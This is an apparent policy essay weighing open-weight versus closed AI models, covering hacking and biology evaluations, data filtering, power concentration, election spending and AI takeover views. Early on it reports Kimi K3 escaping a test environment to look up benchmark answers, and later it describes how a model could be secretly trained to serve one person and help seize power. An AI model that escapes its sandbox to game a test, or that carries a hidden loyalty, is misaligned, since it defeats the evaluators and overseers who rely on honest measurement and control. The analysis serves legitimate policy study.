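As AISI points out, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban customers, repair weak safeguards or withdraw it. Users can also remove any safeguards the model came with. A little monitoring may still be possible, because cloud companies know which open models they are hosting and could help a developer look for misuse, but nobody can monitor a copy on a private machine.

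Publishing weights also limits what a developer can do when a model misbehaves without anyone asking it to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. When the escape drew attention in August, K3's weights were already public, so Moonshot could correct only the next version.

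Some open models have few safeguards to remove. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, even though the testers hadn't modified it, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

Closed models aren't a perfectly safe alternative. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were closed models that OpenAI was testing with their hacking refusals turned down. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). A fair assessment of open models has to compare them with closed models as companies actually run them.

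### How to assess marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for making this comparison:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how large the risk already is without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with older tools or with closed models.
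5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The result of the fourth step depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose criminals manage 100 serious break-ins a year with older tools, and would manage 120 with the closed models they can rent or 130 with a new open model. The open model adds 30 break-ins compared with older tools, but only 10 compared with closed models.

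Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. An open model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, is less alarming if the same information is on the internet. Using the same framework, the researchers did find a considerable marginal risk from open image models, which people had already used to make sexual images of real individuals without their consent.

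### A cyber case

Even without open models, a criminal gang that wants to break into a small company's network poses a high risk, because free tools already help attackers find weaknesses and the gang needs only one, while the company has to protect against all of them. The company may have several layers of security, and its software suppliers may pay outsiders who report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues examined a similar case in early 2024. They knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find flaws automatically, and judged the marginal risk from open models to be low.

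Tests from 2026 make that judgement look out of date. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so on about 20.

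AISI's December comparison of K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 used newer, better protected networks. K3.1 Pro completed an attack on the easiest network in three out of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. Martin reports that each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, which would buy very little of a skilled hacker's time. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and can block dangerous requests, so publishing K3.1 Pro's weights gave criminals hacking ability that they could not easily have rented.

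The marginal risk to poorly defended networks is therefore probably no longer low. But these tests measure ability and don't show how many criminals use open models. The simulated networks also had no human defenders, and AISI cautions that a model that succeeds in these tests may fail against a well-defended company.

The last two steps concern new defences and the assumptions behind them. Companies can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws. But Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and would invest in using them. Both assumptions probably hold for large technology companies, but neither holds for a dental practice with no security staff.

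The case also exposes a weakness in the framework. If developers compare each release only with the latest rival, a series of releases that each look harmless can add up to a large increase in risk. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own hacking test, slightly above K3.1 Pro's 81%, so K3.1 Pro adds almost nothing by that comparison. Yet both models are far ahead of K3, which scored 33.3%. Comparing releases with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of the year, would avoid this problem.

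### A biological case

The existing risk that somebody with no laboratory training will make a dangerous virus appears low, since few people try and most of them fail. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism incidents is zero. Existing defences include checks by companies that make DNA to order. Much of the relevant information is already public, and Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to it. They add that finding information may not be the main obstacle.

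Practical skill is a more likely obstacle. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices acquire it. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

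The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times. Both groups said YouTube helped them most.

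The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study is weak evidence about later models. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the best open models of late 2026 are well ahead of these in general ability. Some of the failures also look temporary. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people are getting used to working with AI. People with scientific training might also have gained more, because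 they could recognise bad advice.

The trial was also easier than a real attack because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Somebody would need to repeat the trial with late-2026 models to find out what those models add, and ideally a developer would do so before publishing the weights.

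### Can developers leave the danger out?

Most safeguards train a model to withhold dangerous information it has learned. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it and users have nothing to uncover.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on biology. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on filtered text. A program searched every document for terms linked to dangerous biology. One version of the filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. In a more selective version, a small AI model read the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept those it considered harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

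The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary model on questions about biology that could help somebody make a weapon, scoring no better than chance on one version of the test. They did as well as the ordinary model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 rounds of this training, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

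The results are encouraging, but Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as these models and may be better at working out what its developers removed. The test questions also covered harmless knowledge related to weapons, which is only a rough substitute for the ability to build a weapon. And a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find such information hardly needs the model to repeat it, though the model might still help by explaining it. None of the defences they tested withstood every combination of attacks.

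Moonshot tried something similar for hacking, but started later in the process. It built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and noticed that the model's hacking ability rose as it did so. Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text and practice tasks mixed in with ordinary programming material, then removed the security text and tasks and kept the rest (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Moonshot's test of turning recently disclosed flaws into working attacks, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material.

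Without the removal, the further training would have raised the score by about 57 points from K3's 33.3%, and the removal cancelled only about a sixth of that rise. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what attackers can do, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's result for Mythos 5 is broadly consistent with that claim.

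Filtering will probably work better for biology than for hacking. Almost no one needs a model that knows how to make a virus more infectious, but a model has to understand how programs fail to be good at programming. Removing everything that helps an attacker would probably make it worse at writing secure software. Moonshot left K3's original training in place, so a developer that filtered from the start might get better results than Moonshot did.

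### Why hacking and biology may need different rules

The signatories of the open-weights letter think that wide access to capable models helps defenders. Whether they are right depends on the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with stopping one. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more. For attacks that use undiscovered software flaws, its model suggests that extra investment first helps attackers and later helps defenders.

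A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, the company that makes it fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker searches independently with equally good tools. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker finds ten, of which the company has probably fixed one, leaving nine that the attacker can use. Better tools change the result as follows:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
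|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

AI could therefore make software much less safe for a time and eventually make it safer than it was before. It also matters who gets the better model first. If the company has the better model and finds 90 of 100 flaws while the attacker finds 50%, the attacker has only five left to use. If their positions are reversed, the attacker has 45. This is a good reason to give defenders the strongest models first, and they already get some head start because open models lag behind closed ones.

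The example assumes that the company fixes flaws before anyone exploits them. Software makers can often write a fix within days and send it to millions of computers overnight. But many hospitals and small firms install fixes late or run old machines that no longer receive them, so the balance is worse for them than the table shows.

Amodei worries that a capable enough model could help somebody make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials. Protecting people from it would take much longer than sending out a software update. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American covid-19 vaccine programme, as evidence that defence against a new pathogen takes years even in the best case. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December, which was exceptionally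 fast. Manufacturers and health services still needed many more months to reach most people.

Garfinkel and Dafoe raise biological weapons only as an open question. Defenders may have better options than vaccines, such as cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of good masks, which would help against many pathogens, including unknown ones. But someone would have to pay for these measures and install air-cleaning equipment in millions of buildings, and a six-month head start is far too short for that.

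A single rule for hacking and biological risks is therefore hard to justify. A delay of several months can make it reasonable to publish a model that is good at hacking, provided defenders use the time to fix security flaws, but it does little to reduce the danger from a model that makes biological attacks much easier.

### Should governments wait for a first disaster?

Alexander calls himself neutral on open weights and challenges both sides. He asks people who want to restrict open models why they should use their political influence on this now. He argues that voters and politicians dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after one happens. If criminals do billions of dollars of damage with an open model, governments will probably ban such models without pressure from safety campaigners. He would save early action for dangers that give no warning, such as a superintelligent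 system that hides its intentions until it can win.

He tells advocates of open weights that he would be shocked if they avoided even a small disaster, but he still thinks the potential benefits are large enough that they deserve a chance to try. He also criticises Anthropic's statement for supporting open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" without explaining what should happen once most good open models have them. He says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year.

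His argument for waiting is fairly convincing for hacking, since attacks are common and society can recover from most of them. In biology, he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would likely come first and provoke a ban. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attack between those two stages.

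A ban imposed after the first attack could not recall the model that the attacker used. Companies could respond to a wave of hacking by fixing the flaws that the model exploits, but after a biological attack the model would remain useful to the next attacker for years.

### Anthropic's position

In its statement of 27 July, Anthropic said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models. Amodei, who wrote the statement, calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that China or another authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for war or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks banning American companies from using Chinese models would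 address neither fear, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He proposes three measures instead:

- Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
- Act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on huge numbers of answers from somebody else's.
- Require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release, and exempt weaker ones.

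Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including David Sacks, suspected a commercial motive. Amodei opposes a ban, which he acknowledges would protect American AI companies from competition. But a crackdown on distillation would also help Anthropic compete with cheaper rivals, whether or not it improved security.

#### The dispute over distillation

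Distillation takes much less compute than training a model from scratch. Amodei argues that it lets Chinese laboratories build better models than their limited chip supply would otherwise allow, bringing them within a few months of the American frontier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weak results in hacking tests. If Fable refused most hacking requests, Moonshot could have learned little about hacking from its answers.

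If so, Fable's refusals gave only brief protection. Three months later, K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking, and Moonshot traced the improvement to its own training data and tasks. Stopping distillation might slow Chinese laboratories, but it would not reliably keep dangerous skills out of their models.

Mishcon de Reya finds it awkward for the AI industry to complain about distillation when it has itself been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. The firm also doubts that existing law suits such complaints. Breach of contract is usually the strongest claim, because customers accept terms of service that can forbid distillation. But those terms don't bind anyone who never agreed to them, such as a laboratory that gets a model's answers from a third party.

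#### Who would pay for testing?

Anthropic can afford mandatory tests more easily than a small team that gives its model away. Suppose a full set of tests costs $2 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about 15 minutes, but the same sum could exceed a university project's whole budget.

Amodei proposes exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but doesn't want AI laboratories to set the threshold alone. A fixed threshold would also catch more small developers each year as cheap models became more capable.

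### Tests, delays and bans

Testing before release can reveal some of a model's dangers, as the joint British and American assessment of K3 did. The two institutes reported on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. They found that K3 was well behind the frontier in hacking, but that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, and neither institute had the power to stop the release. A mandatory test would need a rule about which results block publication, and testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards.

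A delay is simpler, because nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous, but it helps only if defenders use the time. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to gain the abilities of today's closed frontier models in 2027. Two of OpenAI's closed models have already broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, where both K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed. Companies therefore have some months to prepare for open models that can do the same.

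A ban on Chinese models would mostly affect people who obey it, since a criminal could still download the weights from a foreign site.

| Policy | Effect on hacking | Effect on biological attacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Shows whether a model gives attackers something new | Could stop a dangerous release before anyone is hurt | Tests can miss abilities, and foreign developers may refuse them |
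| Delayed release | Gives defenders time to fix flaws | Small, since vaccines and better buildings take years | Organisations that update slowly gain little |
| Ban on Chinese models | Small, since criminals can ignore it | Small, for the same reason | Cuts off lawful users and reduces competition |

Testing and delay work best together. If tests showed that a model was better at hacking than any earlier open model, its developer could give defenders access for a few months before publishing the weights. If tests showed that the model made biological attacks substantially easier, the developer should keep the weights private until it had removed the dangerous knowledge and the model had passed the tests again.

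Such a rule would have to cover Chinese developers, since they publish the strongest open models. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Moonshot's decision to trim K3.1 Pro had a modest effect, but it suggests that at least one Chinese laboratory accepts that some abilities justify holding back.

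## Is AI safer in many hands or in few?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model from the public still has the model. Testing models and delaying their release protects people from outsiders who would misuse the models, but it leaves the most capable systems with a few companies and the governments they work with. Some people consider this concentration more dangerous than misuse by outsiders.

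### The case against concentration

Zuckerberg made this case in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026. According to the Washington Examiner, he assumed that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive, and asked who would have access to it. In a longer essay that Meta published on 10 August, he proposed "personal superintelligence", an agent for each person that pursues that person's goals.

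Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better lawyers. He makes much the same argument about hacking and business. He also thinks no single system could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict, so he would rather have many systems that check each other.

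Equal access to AI may not give people equal power, though the lawyer example assumes it does. Meta plans to auction extra compute, so a tenant with the free version might have one agent working on her case while her landlord pays for 1,000. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg expects the police and armed forces to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more compute and so can get more intelligence from the same models. By that reasoning, large companies will stay ahead of their customers. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer now would still be better off than she is today.

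The agents may also be less independent than Zuckerberg's argument requires. If a billion people use Muse, their agents all have the same weights, and a flaw in the model affects them all at once. He would like several laboratories to build models with different values. That would help, but it would provide a handful of checks instead of a billion. Platformer objects that he redefines AI safety as a question of who holds power, when people may not be able to control the systems at all.

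### How AI could help a small group seize power

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines the danger of concentrating AI in few hands. Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

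Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person, then sell it to the government and the armed forces. Or a small group could keep for itself a model far better than any other at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

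Wide access protects well against a small group keeping powerful AI to itself, because other people could use similar models to detect and resist the group. It does little to protect against an army of machines that obeys one person. It could even make a model with a secret loyalty more dangerous, since the model could do more for the person it secretly serves if many offices used it. Publishing the weights would not reliably expose the loyalty, because nobody can identify it by examining them.

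Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend narrower protections. Developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and outsiders should audit the systems for hidden loyalties. Several independent bodies should have access to the strongest capabilities, so that no single group has them to itself. A dozen such bodies might be enough, so this is a reason to avoid a monopoly but only a weak reason to give the weights to everybody. The danger also depends on governments handing over much of their military and official work to AI, which none has yet done.

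### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument on the other side in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other scientists would have worked it out, and they could not have confiscated all the glass. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen. Bostrom considers it good luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium,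 which are very hard to make.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake.
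- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He claims only that nobody can reasonably be confident that the hypothesis is false.

The more damage an attack could do, the harder it must be to carry out for people to be safe. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a virus that kills billions, a single success would be a global catastrophe.

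### How the risk grows with the number of users

Suppose *n* people are capable of causing a disaster, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance, *p*, of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Capable users | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
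| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 100 million | More than 99.9% |

This helps to answer Zuckerberg's point that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem. In the example, a million capable people would cause one disaster every ten years on average, which would look reassuring, but 100 million would cause ten a year without anyone becoming more malicious.

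The one-in-ten-million figure is invented, however, and the result depends heavily on it. At one in ten billion, even 100 million capable users would produce only a 1% chance of a disaster each year. Having a model also doesn't make someone capable of causing one, because an attacker may still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. In the Boston trial, AI did little to improve novices' practical skill.

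The calculation also leaves out defenders. If better defences stopped 99 of every 100 attacks, the risk from 10 million capable users would fall from 63% to about 1%. The calculation also assumes that people act independently, but Bostrom expects one attack to inspire others, and a single software update can protect millions of people. The chance of at least one attack is a sensible measure of risk for pandemics but a poor one for hacking, because hacking already happens every day.

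The largest omission is the danger from the few who would still have the technology if everyone else were shut out. Suppose only five companies had the strongest models, and each had a 1% chance per year of using its model to seize power or letting somebody else do so. The chance of at least one such event would be about 5% a year, as high as the risk from roughly half a million capable strangers in the table's example. Nobody can estimate either risk well, so the calculation alone can't show that AI is safer in few hands.

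The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger from small groups is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he replies to Bostrom that he has yet to see data showing that individuals are doing more and more damage with guns, poison, germs or hacking. He also worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy. His point about the data is a fair objection to claims about a general trend, but it is less reassuring about a technology that can give an amateur an expert's help, because past data come from a time when amateurs had no such help.

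Bostrom thinks a general defence against black balls would need constant surveillance of everyone in the world and much stronger global governance, because he considers a halt to all technological development unrealistic and extremely harmful. But whoever ran the surveillance could use it to stay in power, which is what Zuckerberg and Davidson fear. Bostrom also warns that a technology could give powerful states strong reasons to attack first.

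### Buterin's proposal to put defence first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, looks for a way to avoid both mass surveillance and easy mass destruction. In "My techno-optimism", an essay published weeks after Andreessen's manifesto in 2023, he agreed that technology usually does good but argued that people should choose which kinds to accelerate. He called his position d/acc, where the "d" stands for defence, and also for decentralisation and democracy. He would speed up inventions that protect people without giving anyone power over others, such as faster vaccine development, cleaner indoor air, more secure software and tools that help the public check claims.

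Buterin thinks freedom survives more easily where defence is easy, and cites mountainous Switzerland as an example. If clean air stopped most infections from spreading indoors, a government would have less reason to watch everybody who might make a virus. In the calculation above, good defences lower *p*, so *n* can grow with less added risk.

The weak point of d/acc is that many capabilities serve both attack and defence. The ability to find software flaws does, and a model that helps to design a vaccine may also help to design a toxin. A general-purpose model has many such capabilities, so its developer can't release it for defence alone. An air filter is much easier to classify as defensive because it has little use in an attack. Buterin's proposal is therefore good advice about what governments and donors should fund, but it often can't settle whether a laboratory should publish its next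 model.

The defences also have to arrive in time, and Buterin evidently doubts that putting defence first will always be enough. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that if legal liability proved too weak, governments might need a way to cut the world's industrial-scale computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

### Access, weights and a say in decisions

Putting AI in many hands may mean letting many people use a model, giving many people its weights, or giving many people a say in how its owner runs it. Meta offers a good deal of access to its models, some access to their weights and very little say in how it runs them.

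Anyone can use the free version of Meta's AI, but Meta sets the terms and can change the model. In August, Meta's policies allowed it to train on nearly every interaction with Meta AI, Axios reported, though the company had recently added an incognito mode. People who run Muse Glimmer on their own computers avoid this but get a weaker model.

Users have no vote on what Meta trains next. Zuckerberg says he should not be the only person to decide how Meta deploys superintelligence, and he is giving the company's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and review each release. This is better than leaving the decision to one man, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

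In a reply summarised by Shimabukuro (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel criticises Meta's approach as "home ownership in a company town" because Meta would distribute access to the system but keep power over it.

The danger from strangers depends mostly on who can use a model and whether its weights are public, since a company can supervise its customers only while it keeps the weights private. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and nobody could buy a synthesis machine for home use. The danger from owners depends mostly on who oversees them. A regulator with the power to inspect the training might stop a company from training a secret loyalty into its model, which even millions of subscribers can't do.

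A country could therefore let everyone use capable models, keep the weights of the most dangerous ones private and put their owners under several independent overseers, but it would still face some hard choices. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what people do with their agents. This would protect users from a snooping company or government, but it would also stop Meta from noticing that somebody was planning an attack. He also wants laboratories to help the police identify people who misuse AI, which they couldn't do by reading conversations held in a private mode like this.

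### Who profits from each argument?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A safety rule can favour large developers by imposing fixed costs, such as mandatory tests, that small developers struggle to pay. A company can also help to write the rule, or hire the officials who enforce it.

In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture by spreading fear. He warned that they might drive open models out of existence and leave a few companies in control of AI. Michael Burry instead suspects AI executives of wanting an excuse for slower growth.

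Whether a safety rule protects incumbents depends on how legislators write it. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is hard to see the law as a barrier to start-ups. LeCun's charge would fit a law that required every developer to hold a licence much better. Burry's suspicion might explain why executives spoke up in 2026, but Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, when he had no revenue to protect.

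Advocates of openness have just as much to gain, since open models bring customers to Nvidia and the cloud companies. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away to weaken its rivals' hold on the market. Zuckerberg's essay is partly an advertisement, because it contrasts Meta's personal agents with other laboratories' products for companies and governments.

### What the election money bought

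Both sides also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the total for AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that they spent most of it before November.

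| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million), among others |
| New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

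*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money does not go towards elections.

Neither side had a clear advantage in money during the primaries. By late June, groups that favour faster innovation had spent $22 million and groups that favour safety nearly $28 million, according to Fortune (2026). But Leading the Future had more in reserve. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that it and its affiliates said in April they had raised more than $140 million.

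The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, about two-fifths of their total primary spending, and Stan's figures add up to slightly more. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier candidate.

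Both networks still had high success rates after that primary, though a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much the choice of races matters, using the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that inspired the AI committees. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

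By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. The largest amount spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan adds that most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, and that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

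These losses are weak evidence of whether AI advertising persuades voters. Democrats won both houses, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks the Democrats won partly because of anger about data centres, which no committee had paid to create.

Winning seats may not have been the super PACs' main aim. Molly White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that they largely wanted to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI regulation. If some politicians kept quiet to avoid an $8 million campaign against them, the money had an effect that election results can't show. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, was not deterred. He attacked the super PACs' money and won his race for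 the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### Does it matter who is paying?

A motive can explain why somebody makes an argument without showing that the argument is wrong. The formula for the risk of at least one disaster gives the same result whether Amodei or Huang uses it. A critic can challenge the formula by checking whether users act independently or by pointing out that it ignores the danger from a few powerful owners, but not by showing that Anthropic would profit from a testing rule.

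Someone's motives matter more when the public has to take their word for a fact. Only Meta knows how it divides its compute, and only Anthropic sees all of its internal tests. Each has a reason to present the facts favourably, so outsiders should give more weight to results that independent testers have repeated, as AISI did for Moonshot's account of its model's hacking skills. Arguments that a company makes against its own interest also deserve notice, as when Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models that compete with Anthropic's.

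Money also affects which arguments people hear. Leading the Future and Public First paid to promote opposite views on regulation, but neither has an obvious reason to advertise Goodman's common-carrier rules for compute. Those rules would make few people rich and would reduce the power of the companies that own most of the world's AI chips.

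## How likely is frontier AI to cause a catastrophe?

Estimates of the probability that frontier AI will cause a catastrophe range from zero to near certainty. Some of the danger comes from people, such as criminals who misuse a model or owners who use one to seize power. But most of the alarm in 2026 was about AI takeover, in which AI systems end up in control.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, described an AI takeover in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that, in this scenario, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military.

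Whether people find this likely depends largely on how they answer four questions:

- Does training give AI systems aims that their developers did not intend?
- How fast will AI improve AI?
- Will failures be small before they are large?
- Can people undo their mistakes?

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known case that the risk is manageable. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

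One argument that a catastrophe is unlikely starts from the difference between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them. Managers and regulators demand more evidence before handing riskier work to AI, so it will probably gain responsibility slowly. A system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would probably have failed at easier jobs first, so nobody would have put it in charge of anything important.

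Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that however intelligent a system is, it can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows, and people can limit that access. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, using existing engineering tools such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They doubt that AI can become far better than trained people at persuasion or at forecasting world events, because chance limits how well anyone can do either.

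They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them, and in research that reduces uncertainty about AI. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers would worsen inequality and leave everyone dependent on those developers' security.

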